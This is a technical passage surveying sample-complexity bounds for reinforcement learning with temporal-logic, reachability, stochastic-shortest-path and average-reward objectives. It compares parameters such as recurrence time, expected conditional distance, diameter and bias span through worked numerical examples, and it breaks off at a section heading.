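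The learner explores in the style of R-MAX until it has estimated every transition probability to within ε/(NT), where N is the number of states of the original MDP. It then returns the policy with the highest estimated T-step probability of success. This policy is within 3ε of the optimum, because ignoring successes after step T adds at most ε to the gap and estimation errors add at most 2ε.

How long other policies take does not matter here. A policy's probability of succeeding within T steps is never higher than its probability of eventually succeeding, so planning for T steps only leaves out a slow policy's late successes. The size of the automaton does not affect the number of samples either, because the automaton adds no unknown probabilities, but the formula can influence T.

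However, the bound on T is not enough by itself, because the proof also requires the learned model to have exactly the same possible transitions as the real MDP. The rare-exit example is a counterexample to Fu and Topcu's argument that this holds once all states are known. The optimal policy there satisfies G *safe* from the first step, so T is minimal whatever the exit probability p, but a learner that has not observed the exit will consider the risky action safe. Perez and colleagues accordingly list knowledge of the possible transitions as a requirement of the method. The learner must also be able to restart in a random state when it seems to be stuck.

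Fu and Topcu tested the method on an MDP with eight states, using T = 15 and δ = 0.05. All states became known after 274,968 steps for a target accuracy of 0.01, after 136,403 steps for 0.02 and after 55,321 steps for 0.05. The largest error in any of the final policies was 0.00445.

These step counts grow in proportion to 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². This is because the test for known transitions multiplies the critical value of the confidence interval by the variance of the estimate instead of its standard deviation. For a transition of probability 0.5 and a target accuracy of 0.01, about 17,600 samples are enough to pass this test, while a standard confidence interval would need 1.2 billion. So the experiment shows that the learner can find good policies, but it uses fewer samples than the theorem requires.

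### The ω-PAC algorithm

Perez and colleagues' algorithm, ω-PAC, does not need to know the possible transitions or restart in random states. It needs reset access and an upper bound T on the ε-recurrence time of the MDP, which for an LTL task is the product MDP. A state-action pair is known after k samples. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Build a model that uses the observed frequencies for known pairs. Every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state where the run counts as successful.
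2. Compute an optimal memoryless policy for this model.
3. Stop and return the policy if it can meet only known pairs within T steps.
4. Otherwise follow it for T steps from the starting state, update the counts and return to step 1.

The threshold k should make every estimated transition probability accurate to within ε/(|S|T). By Hoeffding's inequality, with δ split over the |S||A| pairs, Perez and colleagues set

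k = ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T² / (2ε²).

With this threshold, the returned policy is 6ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ.

### Where the 6ε comes from

For a fixed policy, the learned chain differs from the real one by an error of at most |S| · ε/(|S|T) = ε/T at each step. These errors add up, as they do with fixed-length rewards, so the probability of reaching any particular set of states within T steps differs between the two chains by at most ε.

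The argument so far covers only the first T steps, and the recurrence time extends it to the rest of the run. A run of T steps visits every state of a recurrent set with probability at least 1−ε in the real chain and at least 1−2ε in the learned chain. Such a set is also recurrent in the learned chain. The learner never records a transition that does not exist, so the set has no new exits, and the visits within T steps show that its states are still connected.

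The probabilities of where a run settles therefore differ by at most 2ε between the two chains. Their chances of reaching a successful recurrent set within T steps differ by at most another ε, so the value of any policy differs between them by at most 3ε. The learner may underestimate the optimal policy's value by up to 3ε and overestimate its own policy's value by up to 3ε, so the policy it chooses may be up to 6ε worse than the optimal one.

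The definition of the recurrence time, read literally, is too weak to support the claim that the states stay connected. Suppose a run starts in a, stays there with probability 0.99 per step and otherwise moves to b. From b it returns to a with probability 10⁻¹² per step. The two states form one recurrent set, so the run visits a infinitely often with probability 1. For ε = 0.05 the recurrence time is only 322, because the run usually spends some time in a and then some time in b, visiting each at least twice. The learner will almost certainly not observe a return from b, and will give the formula G F a the value 0.

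The proof works if the run has to visit every state in the set and then visit them all again, since each state is then followed at some point by every other. This change does not affect the recurrence times in the table above.

Optimism keeps the learner making progress for the same reason as in R-MAX. If the current policy's value is more than α below the optimum, a run reaches an unknown state-action pair with probability at least α, and does so within T steps with probability at least α−ε. With probability at least 1−2δ, the learner's policy is 9ε-optimal on all but O(|S|³|A|T³/ε⁴) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

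### A gridworld and a chain

Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid in which the agent must visit two cells again and again and avoid a trap. Its four actions are diagonal directions. Choosing north-east, for example, moves the agent north with probability 0.4 and east with probability 0.4, and otherwise leaves it in place. The product has 12 states, and the recurrence time is 19. With ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10, the required accuracy is

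ε/(|S|T) = 0.05/228 ≈ 0.00022,

and the threshold is

k = ln(960) / (2 × 0.00022²) ≈ 7.1 × 10⁷.

That is 71 million samples for each of 48 pairs, or 3.4 billion in total, and the theorem guarantees only a policy within 6ε = 0.3 of the optimum. To guarantee 0.05, the user would have to set ε = 1/120, which raises k to at least 2.6 billion. The formula also omits a small correction, needed because Hoeffding's inequality covers one next state at a time. Splitting δ over all 12 possible next states raises the original threshold from 71 million to 97 million.

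The run took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy. The theorem limits the number of steps with a policy worse than 9ε-optimal to 1.3 × 10¹³, which would take more than three months even at a million steps per second.

To see how many samples the algorithm needs in practice, Perez and colleagues tested it on a chain with eight states, two actions and a recurrence time of 8. One action moves along the chain. The other leads to success with probability 1/2 in the first state, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. For ε = 1/60 and δ = 1/10, the formula gives a threshold of k ≈ 4.3 × 10⁷. They ran the algorithm 20 times at each of several thresholds up to that value, and far smaller ones were typically enough.

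This is plausible, because a learner often needs only rough estimates to rank two actions correctly, while the proof requires the same fine accuracy for every transition. But a user cannot determine from the result for one chain which smaller k is safe in an unknown MDP.

### From p_min to a recurrence time

A user who knows p_min but not T can use a bound that Perez and colleagues prove for every policy:

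T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

The argument is that a path through all the states has probability at least p_min^|S|. Each attempt at such a path takes |S| steps, and attempts continue until two succeed. The proof is only rough, because visiting every state can take more than |S| steps, for example when a run has to return to a central state between visits to the others.

In the gridworld, p_min is 0.2 and p_min¹² is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The bound on T is therefore 2 × 10¹⁰, compared with a true value of 19. Since k grows with T², using the bound would raise the threshold from 7 × 10⁷ to about 9 × 10²⁵ samples per pair.

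The same exponent appears in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024). The learner uses p_min to determine which transitions are possible, then treats the LTL task as reaching good states while avoiding bad ones. Its regret over K episodes grows like √K, and in gridworld tests it converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC.

But before the learner can examine a state's transitions, it has to find a policy that reaches that state, which it does with a routine modelled on ω-PAC. Even the best policy may reach the state with a probability as low as p_min^|S|, so Majumdar and colleagues require an accuracy of p_min^|S|/18. For 12 states and p_min = 0.2, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. They call the procedure polynomial, although its sample bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

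### Slow policies that nobody would use

Recurrence times can be exponential in the number of states. An example is a corridor of 20 steps that ends in *goal*, where the agent stays. In each cell, the action "walk" always moves the agent one step forward, while "jump" moves it one step forward with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends it back to the beginning.

A policy that always walks reaches *goal* after 20 steps and has a recurrence time of 21. A policy that always jumps needs 20 successes in a row, which takes 2²¹ − 2 steps on average, or about 2.1 million. Its recurrence time for ε = 0.05 is about 6.3 million. The bound from p_min gives 325 million, so here it is only about 50 times too large.

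The recurrence time of an MDP is a maximum over all policies, including policies that jump, which nobody would choose. ω-PAC therefore needs T = 6.3 million. With δ = 0.1, this raises k from 2.6 × 10⁸ to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ samples per state-action pair. T = 20 would be enough for Fu and Topcu's method, because it depends only on the optimal policy.

The maximum nevertheless gives ω-PAC information that Fu and Topcu's learner must get in another way. In the rare-exit example, nobody would want the policy that always takes the risky action either. Its recurrence time is about 3/p, so a user who declares that no recurrence time exceeds 300 for ε = 0.05 is also declaring that p is at least 0.00997. If the maximum left out this slow policy, the declared T would put no bound on p, and the learner could mistake the risky action for the safe one. However, the maximum also includes slow policies whose slowness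 could not hide anything the learner needs to know.

### Two causes of a long recurrence time

A run may take long to reach a recurrent set, or to visit all of it after arriving. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, measure these delays separately for tasks that require visiting a target set infinitely often. The transient time B is the largest expected number of steps before a run enters a recurrent set, over all starting states and deterministic memoryless policies. The second parameter, p, is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities inside maximal end components, which are those that no other end component contains. It can be much larger than p_min because it does not cover transitions that leave these components or lie outside them.

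With a generative model, their algorithm needs a number of samples per pair of order

1/p + B/ε²,

up to logarithms. It first uses the samples to identify the largest end components, then collapses each into a single state and solves the remaining reachability problem. Wagner and colleagues also allow a second target set that the run must visit infinitely often with at least a given probability, and the bound keeps the same form.

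They show with a small example that B alone is not enough to bound the number of samples. The first action leads to success with probability 1/2. The second leads to a pair of states, only one of which is a target, and the run can return from the non-target state to the target with probability β per step. The second action therefore succeeds with probability 1 if β is positive and fails if β is zero. Every policy enters a recurrent set within two steps in either case, so B stays at most 2, but the number of samples needed to detect the return grows like 1/β. The recurrence time also grows like 1/β, so it covers this case.

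B is also a maximum over all policies, but a slow policy affects this bound much less than ω-PAC's. In the corridor, B is about 2.1 million, and for ε = 0.05 the term B/ε² is about 8 × 10⁸, compared with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for ω-PAC. This rough comparison leaves out logarithms and an unspecified constant. The bounds also assume different access to samples, since a generative model can supply them from any state, while ω-PAC must reach each state from the start.

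Wagner and colleagues prove that both terms in their bound are necessary, up to logarithmic factors. Perez and colleagues give no lower bound for learning with resets, so their work does not settle how much of the T³ factor is necessary.

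## Expected distance to the target

The recurrence time of an MDP covers every policy, including slow ones, but if the task is only to reach a target, it is enough to know how long one good policy takes. The average number of steps to the target is the obvious measure, but it is infinite if some runs never arrive. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) defines a version that stays finite.

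### Two ways to measure the distance

Let the length of a run be the number of steps before its first visit to a target state, or 0 if it never visits one. The expected conditional distance (ECD) of a policy is the expected length of its runs from the starting state. The ECD of an MDP is the smallest ECD among the policies with the highest probability of reaching the target.

The stochastic shortest path length differs only in that it counts runs that never arrive as infinitely long. If this length is finite, the two measures agree.

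The table compares them for the queue example with p = 0.01. In the second row, the queue can also close, so each wait leads to *goal* with probability 0.01 and to *pit* with probability 0.001.

| Policy | Chance of reaching *goal* | Shortest path length | ECD | Average steps of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Join, queue can close | 0.909 | infinite | 83.6 | 91.9 |
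| Gamble | 0.5 | infinite | 0.5 | 1 |

The ECD is the average number of steps in successful runs multiplied by the chance of success, so it is not a conditional expectation, despite its name. Multiplying by the chance of success is why it falls when the queue can close.

By Markov's inequality, if a policy has an ECD of at most ℓ, the probability that a run reaches the target after more than ℓ/ε steps is at most ε. A learner can therefore stop each run after ℓ/ε steps and reduce the probability of reaching the target by at most ε. A run still under way at that point may still be likely to succeed. In the original queue, a run that has waited 1,000 steps will still reach *goal* with probability 1, but few runs wait that long.

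### How large the distance can be

A small MDP can have a huge ECD. Svoboda and colleagues use a chain that works like the corridor when the agent always jumps, except that each jump succeeds with probability p. The last state is the target. With |S| states, the expected number of steps is

p⁻¹ + p⁻² + … + p^(−|S|+1),

which is at least p^(−|S|+1). For p = 0.1 and ten states, this lower bound is 10⁹, and the exact value is 1,111,111,110.

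The chain involves no decision, so there is nothing to learn. To get a lower bound for learning, Svoboda and colleagues put one decision state at the end of a random walk that takes ℓ−1 steps on average. One of the two actions there leads to the target and the other to a dead end, and the learner does not know which is which.

Suppose the learner outputs a policy after every step. For any δ and ε below 1/2, with probability at least δ, at least

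(1−2δ)(ℓ−2)/2

of these policies are not ε-optimal. The proof has two steps:

1. With probability at least 2δ, the learner needs more than (1−2δ)(ℓ−2) steps to reach the decision state. Otherwise the average could not be as high as ℓ−1, even if every slow run had to start over.
2. Until then, the learner has no information about the two actions, but each policy it outputs has to favour one of them. With probability 1/2, at least half of these policies favour the wrong one.

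If the random walk is the ten-state chain, the whole MDP has twelve states, and for δ = 0.05 the bound is about 500 million bad policies. So no guarantee that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ can cover all reachability tasks, even if the learner knows which transitions are possible.

Svoboda and colleagues conclude that ECD information is necessary for efficient learning. Their theorem shows that the number of samples must grow with the ECD, but it does not show that the learner must be told the ECD's value. In this example, a learner that knows the possible transitions can keep going until it reaches the decision state, and it then needs only one try to find the answer.

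### Exploring only what is close enough

The algorithm of Svoboda and colleagues takes ℓ as an input and needs reset access. Let n be the number of states. For n = 10, ℓ = 20 and ε = 0.1, it works as follows:

1. Sample every action in the starting state on the order of n⁴ℓ²/ε⁴ times, up to logarithms, and mark the state as explored.
2. In the model learned so far, look for an unexplored state that some policy reaches within 6ℓ/ε = 1,200 steps with probability at least ε/(7n), or 1 in 700.
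3. If there is one, follow that policy, restarting after every 1,200 steps, until each action in the new state has enough samples. Then return to step 2.
4. If there is none, compute a policy that uses only explored states and keeps the ECD within ℓ.

The learner may never visit some states, so the proof must show that they hardly matter. If a policy has an ECD of at most ℓ and, with probability at least ε/3, leaves the explored states and then reaches the target, those runs must take at most 3ℓ/ε steps on average. Otherwise they alone would push the ECD above ℓ. By Markov's inequality, at least half of them reach the target within 6ℓ/ε steps. The policy therefore leaves the explored states within that many steps with probability at least ε/6.

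The learned model has a total error of at most ε²/(72nℓ) per step, which adds up to at most ε/(12n) over 6ℓ/ε steps. So even in the learned model, the policy leaves the explored states with probability at least ε/7. There are at most n unexplored states, so for at least one of them, the probability that the policy reaches it first is at least ε/(7n). But step 2 would have found that state. The loss from ignoring the unexplored states is therefore less than ε/3.

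The planning in step 4 is unusual because it must limit the average run length. For each state, number of steps taken so far and remaining distance budget, the algorithm computes the highest possible probability of reaching the target. It stops after 4ℓ/ε steps, which lowers this probability by at most another ε/4, by Markov's inequality. The policy may choose actions at random and may give up at any time, and a run it gives up on counts as having length 0.

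### What the sample bound amounts to

The expected number of samples is of order

n⁶|A|ℓ³ε⁻⁶

times two logarithmic factors. Each of the n|A| state-action pairs needs about n⁴ℓ²/ε⁴ samples, and reaching a state once can take about nℓ/ε² steps. For n = 10, |A| = 2, ℓ = 20 and ε = 0.1,

10⁶ × 2 × 8,000 × 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

At a million steps per second, that would take about 500 years. With δ = 0.05, the logarithms multiply this by about 94. There is also a hidden constant, because the proof requires every transition probability to be accurate to within ε²/(72n²ℓ), or about 7 × 10⁻⁸. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 2,592 × n⁴ℓ²/ε⁴ samples per pair, not counting the logarithms.

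The planning time is also polynomial, of order n⁴|A|ℓ⁷ε⁻¹⁰, which is 2.6 × 10²³ for the same values. Svoboda and colleagues' lower bound grows only linearly in ℓ, so it does not show how much of this time is necessary. They did not test the algorithm in experiments.

### Is the ECD an external parameter?

Svoboda and colleagues call the ECD an external parameter. They argue that a user can choose any ℓ without knowing anything about the environment, whereas p_min and the mixing time are facts about the environment that the user may get wrong. They present their result as the first PAC guarantee for reachability that makes no assumption about the environment.

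The theorem holds for any ℓ, but its guarantee depends on ℓ because the learner only has to come within ε of the best policy whose ECD is at most ℓ. In the queue example with p = 0.01, if the user sets ℓ = 10, always joining is excluded, since its ECD is 101. The best permitted policy joins with probability 0.095 and otherwise gambles, which reaches *goal* with probability 0.547 (or 0.559 if it may also give up waiting). For ε = 0.1, the learner may therefore return "always gamble", which succeeds half the time, even though always joining is certain to succeed.

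The theorem guarantees a policy close to the true optimum only if ℓ is at least the ECD of the MDP. The ECD depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so choosing ℓ requires the same kind of knowledge as bounding p_min. The advantage over a bound on p_min is that a wrong guess for ℓ only weakens the guarantee and doesn't invalidate it. E³ has a similar guarantee, which is relative only to policies whose return mixing time is at most T.

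Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee have since described the parameter differently. In a later paper with Palasamudram, they list expected distance among the internal parameters of an MDP, along with the minimum transition probability and the mixing time, and add that such parameters are typically unknown.

The ECD also covers less than those two parameters do. It helps only after an LTL task has been reduced to reachability, and that reduction requires knowing the possible transitions. In the rare-exit example, the distance is 0 however rare the exit is, so a bound on the distance can't help the learner tell the two actions apart. Svoboda and colleagues leave safety and full LTL to future work.

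### Comparison with a deadline

A user who can specify ℓ can also set a deadline of H = 2ℓ/ε steps and get almost the same guarantee. The learner then finds a policy within ε/2 of the best for "reach the target within H steps".

Any policy with an ECD of at most ℓ reaches the target after step H with probability at most ε/2. Its probability of reaching the target by step H is therefore at most ε/2 below its probability of ever reaching it. The learned policy's probability of reaching the target by step H is at most another ε/2 lower, and arrivals after step H can only raise its overall probability. So its probability of ever reaching the target is at most ε below that of the best policy with an ECD of at most ℓ.

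This route takes far fewer steps. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects bounds for fixed-length tasks with a total reward of at most 1, including tasks that give a reward of 1 for arriving on time. One earlier algorithm needs about SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, times log H and other logarithms. With the values above, H = 400 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 8,000 + 4,000 = 12,000 episodes, or 4.8 million steps. The ECD algorithm's 1.6 × 10¹⁶ steps is more than three billion times as many. Both step counts leave out logarithms and constants.

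Zhou and colleagues' bound does not depend on H, but it has a second term of order S⁸A³/ε. For ten states, that term is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ episodes, so the earlier bound is better unless H is extremely large.

The deadline does not limit the average distance of the returned policy. Svoboda and colleagues' definition requires that policy to have an ECD of at most ℓ. However, they acknowledge in their proof that its true ECD may be higher than its ECD in the learned model, and they handle this by counting the delayed runs as failures.

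The ECD therefore mainly helps the user choose a deadline, and the resulting deadline is often longer than necessary. For the queue with an ECD of 101 and ε = 0.1, H is 2,020, although 300 steps are enough for 95 per cent of runs to reach the target.

### Two-player games

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) uses this reduction to a deadline for games with two players, Max and Min. Max tries to reach the target, and Min tries to prevent it. Each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there.

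Their ECD for games is conditional on arrival, so it averages the time to the target only over runs that reach it. Each strategy of Min has a value, which is the shortest such average among the replies by Max that make reaching the target most likely. The ECD of the game is the largest of these values over all strategies of Min.

A four-state game shows why the definition has to cover every strategy of Min, including bad ones. Max can either take an action that leads to the target with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end, or pass the move to Min. Min then has two actions. "Concede" leads to the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a dead end, while "stall" leads to the target with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves the game in the same state.

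Without a deadline, stalling is a mistake, because Max passes the move and eventually reaches the target with probability 1. With a deadline of 100 steps, stalling looks excellent, because Max reaches the target in less than 10 per cent of runs after passing. A deadline for this game must be long enough to reveal the mistake. The ECD is 1,001 steps: one to pass and an average of 1,000 to wait out the stalling. Asadi and colleagues list five other plausible definitions, all of which give at most 2 here.

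If the ECD is at most L, they set the deadline to 2(L+1)/ε and the accuracy to ε/2. The extra 1 is there because the shortest average time may be a limit that no single reply attains. The number of samples is then of order

|S|³|A|L⁷ε⁻¹⁰

times a logarithm. For ten states, two actions, L = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 2.6 × 10²², about a million times the bound for MDPs.

The problem is harder partly because the players learn separately. Each sees the current state only when it is their turn, and neither sees the other's actions, so they cannot estimate the transition probabilities. Instead, they work backwards from the deadline and test which action does best in each state at each step. They also have to cooperate while learning. If Min owned the first state and ended every practice game by moving straight from there to the target, neither player would learn anything about the rest of the game.

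Asadi and colleagues say that assuming a bounded ECD rules out games whose only optimal strategies involve exponentially long waits. They note that a lower bound on p_min gives an upper bound of (1/p_min)^|S| on the expected time to the target, but that the ECD can be much smaller.

### When steps have costs

In a stochastic shortest path (SSP) problem, each step has a known cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1 until the run reaches the goal. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost. A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and the theory assumes that at least one proper policy exists. This assumption excludes the queue example, because no policy can leave *pit*.

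Four quantities describe how long or expensive such a task is:

- B⋆ is the expected cost of the optimal policy from the worst starting state.
- D, the SSP diameter, is the expected number of steps to the goal from the worst starting state, using the fastest policy. It ignores costs and measures only the way to the goal, unlike the diameter for average reward, which considers all pairs of states.
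- T⋆ is the expected number of steps the optimal policy needs from the worst starting state.
- B⋆/c_min is an upper bound on T⋆, where c_min is the smallest cost of a step before the goal.

Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, point out that these quantities satisfy B⋆ ≤ D ≤ T⋆ ≤ B⋆/c_min, and that the gaps can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a traveller in a single state has three actions. The fast road costs 0.5 per step and arrives with probability 0.1 on each step. The slow road costs 0.02 and arrives with probability 0.01. Resting costs 0.001 and changes nothing. The slow road is optimal, with an expected cost of 2 against 5 for the fast road, so B⋆ = 2, D = 10, T⋆ = 100 and B⋆/c_min = 2,000.

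### Why the smallest cost matters

The smallest cost plays the part that the discount factor plays for discounted rewards. If every step costs at least c_min, a policy with an expected cost of V takes at most V/c_min steps on average, so model errors can only accumulate for that long. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, a paper that first appeared in 2021, turn this into a version of the small-error lemma. Suppose a policy is proper in the learned model, where its cost is at most V from every state. Let η be the largest total difference between the learned and true next-state probabilities of any state-action pair. If ηV ≤ 2c_min, the policy is also proper in the real MDP, and its cost there differs by at most

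7ηV²/c_min.

For the slow road with V = 2 and c_min = 0.001, the condition is η ≤ 0.001. To keep the error in cost to at most 0.1, η must be about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

With a generative model, Tarbouriech and colleagues obtain a sample bound whose leading term is B⋆³ΓSA/(c_min ε²), where Γ is the largest number of successor states of any state-action pair. Their algorithm does not need to know B⋆. Chen and colleagues remove the factor Γ and prove that the resulting bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

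The lower bound depends on B⋆/c_min, not T⋆, so a task may need many samples even if its optimal policy is fast. For example, a single state may have one fast action and many slow ones with a low cost per step, all with an expected total cost of about B. The fast action is slightly better and takes T₀ steps on average, while the slow ones take T₁ ≫ T₀. Before choosing the fast action, the learner has to rule out that a slow one is slightly better than it seems. A slow action reaches the goal only about once in T₁ tries, so checking each one takes on the order of T₁B²/ε² samples.

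### When a step can cost nothing

This bound grows without limit as c_min falls to 0, and Chen and colleagues use a two-state example to show that some tasks have no finite sample bound when c_min is 0. In the first state, "leave" goes to the goal at a cost of 0.5, while "stay" costs 0 and has so far always left the learner in the same state. In the second state, every action leads to the goal at a cost of 1.

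As in the rare-exit example, n samples of "stay" can't rule out a transition much rarer than 1/n, even with a generative model. If this transition leads to the second state, always staying eventually costs 1, which is 0.5 more than leaving. If it leads to the goal, always staying eventually reaches the goal at no cost, which is 0.5 less than leaving.

A learner can succeed if it knows an upper bound T̄ on T⋆, because it can then ignore slower policies. Alternatively, the user can ask only for a policy whose expected cost is nearly as low as that of the best policy that reaches the target in at most T steps on average from every state. This guarantee resembles the ECD promise. The table shows the resulting bounds for SA = 40, ε = 0.01 and an optimal cost of 2, again without logarithms and constants.

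| Smallest cost | What the learner knows or aims for | Formula | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No bound on T⋆ | B⋆³SA/(c_min ε²) | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| 0 | T⋆ is at most T̄ = 100 | T̄B⋆²SA/ε² | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 0 | No bound on T⋆ | none | no finite number |
| 0 | Match policies that take at most T = 100 steps | TB_T²SA/ε² | 1.6 × 10⁸ |

In the last row, B_T is the cost of the best policy that respects the limit, and the number is calculated with B_T also equal to 2. Such a policy may have to randomise. Chen and colleagues give an example in which one action reaches the goal at once for a cost of 1, and a free action reaches it with probability 1/3. If the limit is two steps on average, the best policy takes the free action with probability 3/4 at each step and has an expected cost of 0.5.

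Tarbouriech and colleagues had reached a similar goal by raising every cost to at least a small amount ν. They consider only policies whose expected number of steps to the target, from each state, is at most θ times the minimum. The user chooses θ, and the algorithm estimates an upper bound D̂ on the SSP diameter. Setting ν = ε/(2θD̂) adds at most ε/2 to the expected cost of any permitted policy, but the resulting sample complexity bound grows like 1/ε³.

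Chen and colleagues instead use a deadline. Their learner solves a task of fixed length with a large penalty for not reaching the goal, then repeats the resulting policy until it does. If the policy's expected cost, including the penalty, never exceeds the penalty, then continuing to repeat the policy after a missed deadline has an expected cost no greater than the penalty.

The deadline grows only with T·log(1/ε), whereas the deadline derived from the ECD grows with ℓ/ε. This is because T bounds the expected time from every state, while the ECD bounds the average only from the starting state. Since T applies from every state, at least half of the runs still under way reach the target within the next 2T steps, so the share of late runs shrinks exponentially.

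### Low regret and learning without a simulator

Regret in SSP problems behaves differently. Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, prove that for positive costs, the regret over K episodes is of order

B⋆√(SAK) + B⋆S²A,

up to logarithms. The leading term matches the known lower bound, and neither term contains D or a power of T⋆ or 1/c_min. Their algorithm does take B⋆ as an input. For tasks with free steps, they extend the analysis by adding a small cost to each step.

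Tarbouriech and colleagues explain that such a regret bound does not yield a near-optimal policy. Regret counts the costs the learner incurred, and the learner may switch policies in the middle of an episode. It can therefore finish every episode at low cost even if none of its policies is proper, so a policy picked from them at random has no performance guarantee. According to Chen and colleagues, this is why regret stays bounded when c_min is 0 while the sample complexity of finding a good policy does not.

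Without a generative model, even positive costs are not enough for efficient learning. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order A^min(B⋆, S−3)/ε for a learner that must start every episode in the same state, with B⋆ rounded down. With four actions, 23 states, B⋆ = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹³. The difficulty comes from states that the learner rarely reaches. A policy unprepared for these states may incur an exponentially large cost getting from them to the goal, which affects the expected cost even if it happens very rarely.

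In a reachability task, by contrast, a run that enters an unfamiliar state loses at most 1, the value of success, so Svoboda and colleagues can ignore states that are hard to reach and still get a polynomial bound with reset access. Chen and colleagues limit the loss similarly in SSP problems by assuming the learner can always go straight to the goal at a fixed cost J. The exponential term in the lower bound then becomes J/ε, and for positive costs they give an algorithm whose sample bound is polynomial in J, S, A, B⋆, 1/c_min and 1/ε.

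## Diameter and bias span: the parameters of long-run average reward

A task scored by long-run average reward never ends, so the theory measures its difficulty by two quantities other than the distance to a target. The bias span H is the most total reward a run can lose by starting in a bad state. The diameter D is the longest time the fastest policy needs to travel from one state to another.

### Gain and bias

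Suppose a machine is either working or broken. While it works, it earns 1 per step and breaks with probability 0.05. While it is broken, it earns nothing, and the learner can choose "repair", which succeeds with probability 0.2, or "wait", which changes nothing.

The gain g of a policy is its long-run average reward. A policy that always repairs keeps the machine working for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 80 per cent of the time, so its gain is 0.8. The bias of a state s compares the total reward from s with what the gain alone would predict:

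h(s) = lim (E[r_0 + … + r_(T−1)] − Tg) as T grows.

If the policy moves in a cycle, this difference can oscillate forever, and the definition then uses its running average. For an optimal policy, gain and bias satisfy

g + h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) h(s′)].

For the working state, this gives 0.8 = 1 − 0.05 × (h(*working*) − h(*broken*)), so the two biases differ by 4. This difference is the average reward lost to a repair, which takes five steps on average at 0.8 per step. The bias span H is the difference between the largest and smallest bias under the optimal policy, here 4.

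The diameter D depends only on travel times. The fastest policy takes 5 steps on average to get from *broken* to *working* and 20 steps to get from *working* to *broken*, so D is 20.

Suppose instead that the machine breaks with probability 0.0001. The fastest way to reach *broken* now takes 10,000 steps on average, so D is 10,000. But earning income doesn't require reaching *broken*, and a breakdown still loses only about five steps of income, so H is about 5.

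### How the parameters compare

Bartlett and Tewari prove in *REGAL* (2012) that H ≤ D whenever rewards lie between 0 and 1. Consider a run that starts in the state with the lowest bias, travels to the state with the highest bias by the fastest route and acts optimally from there. On the way it earns at least 0 per step, so it falls behind a run that started in the best state by at most g per step. The optimal policy does at least as well, and therefore

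H ≤ g × (expected travel time from the worst state to the best) ≤ D.

For the first machine, the middle term is 0.8 × 5 = 4, which equals H. The argument does not involve the trip from *working* to *broken*, although that trip determines D.

The mixing time also bounds H. Let t be the largest mixing time of any deterministic memoryless policy, measured at ε = 1/4. *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2022) proves that H ≤ 8t. Every t steps, the starting state's influence on the expected reward falls by at least half. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, the total influence is at most a constant multiple of t. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) improves the bound to H ≤ 3t.

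The table compares the three parameters. The shuttle, from the discussion of mixing times, alternates between two states, one of which earns 1.

| MDP | H | D | Largest mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, breaks with probability 0.05 | 4 | 20 | 28 |
| Machine, breaks with probability 0.0001 | 5 | 10,000 | 13,863 |
| The same machine without "wait" | 5 | 10,000 | 7 |
| Shuttle | 0.5 | 1 | infinite |

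In the second row, the mixing time is long only because of the policy that never repairs anything. The last two rows show that neither D nor the mixing time bounds the other. Wang and colleagues establish this with similar examples.

### Communicating and weakly communicating MDPs

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. This is exactly the condition for D to be finite. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good, such as a set-up phase. D is then infinite, but H is not. Bartlett and Tewari give an example in which the first state earns 1−α per step and leads with a small probability to a second state, which earns 1 forever. With α = 0.1 and an exit probability of 0.01, H is 10. (As printed, the example also allows a run to stay in the first state forever, which the definition rules out. Removing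 that action changes neither H nor D.)

Under either assumption, the best achievable average reward is the same from every state, so a learner has a single target value and can recover from its mistakes. The four-state queue example satisfies neither assumption because *goal* and *pit* have no exits.

Without these assumptions, H does not determine how many samples a learner needs. In the rare-exit example, suppose each step in *safe* gives a reward of 1. From either starting state, the optimal policy earns its long-run average reward at every step, so H is 0, but noticing the exit still takes on the order of 1/p samples.

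Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, add the transient time B, which Wagner and colleagues also use. With a generative model, SA(B + H)/ε² samples are enough for any finite MDP and necessary in the worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors. B is 1/p in the rare-exit example. In the queue example with p = 0.01, B and H are both 101.

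### Why H limits the damage from rare transitions

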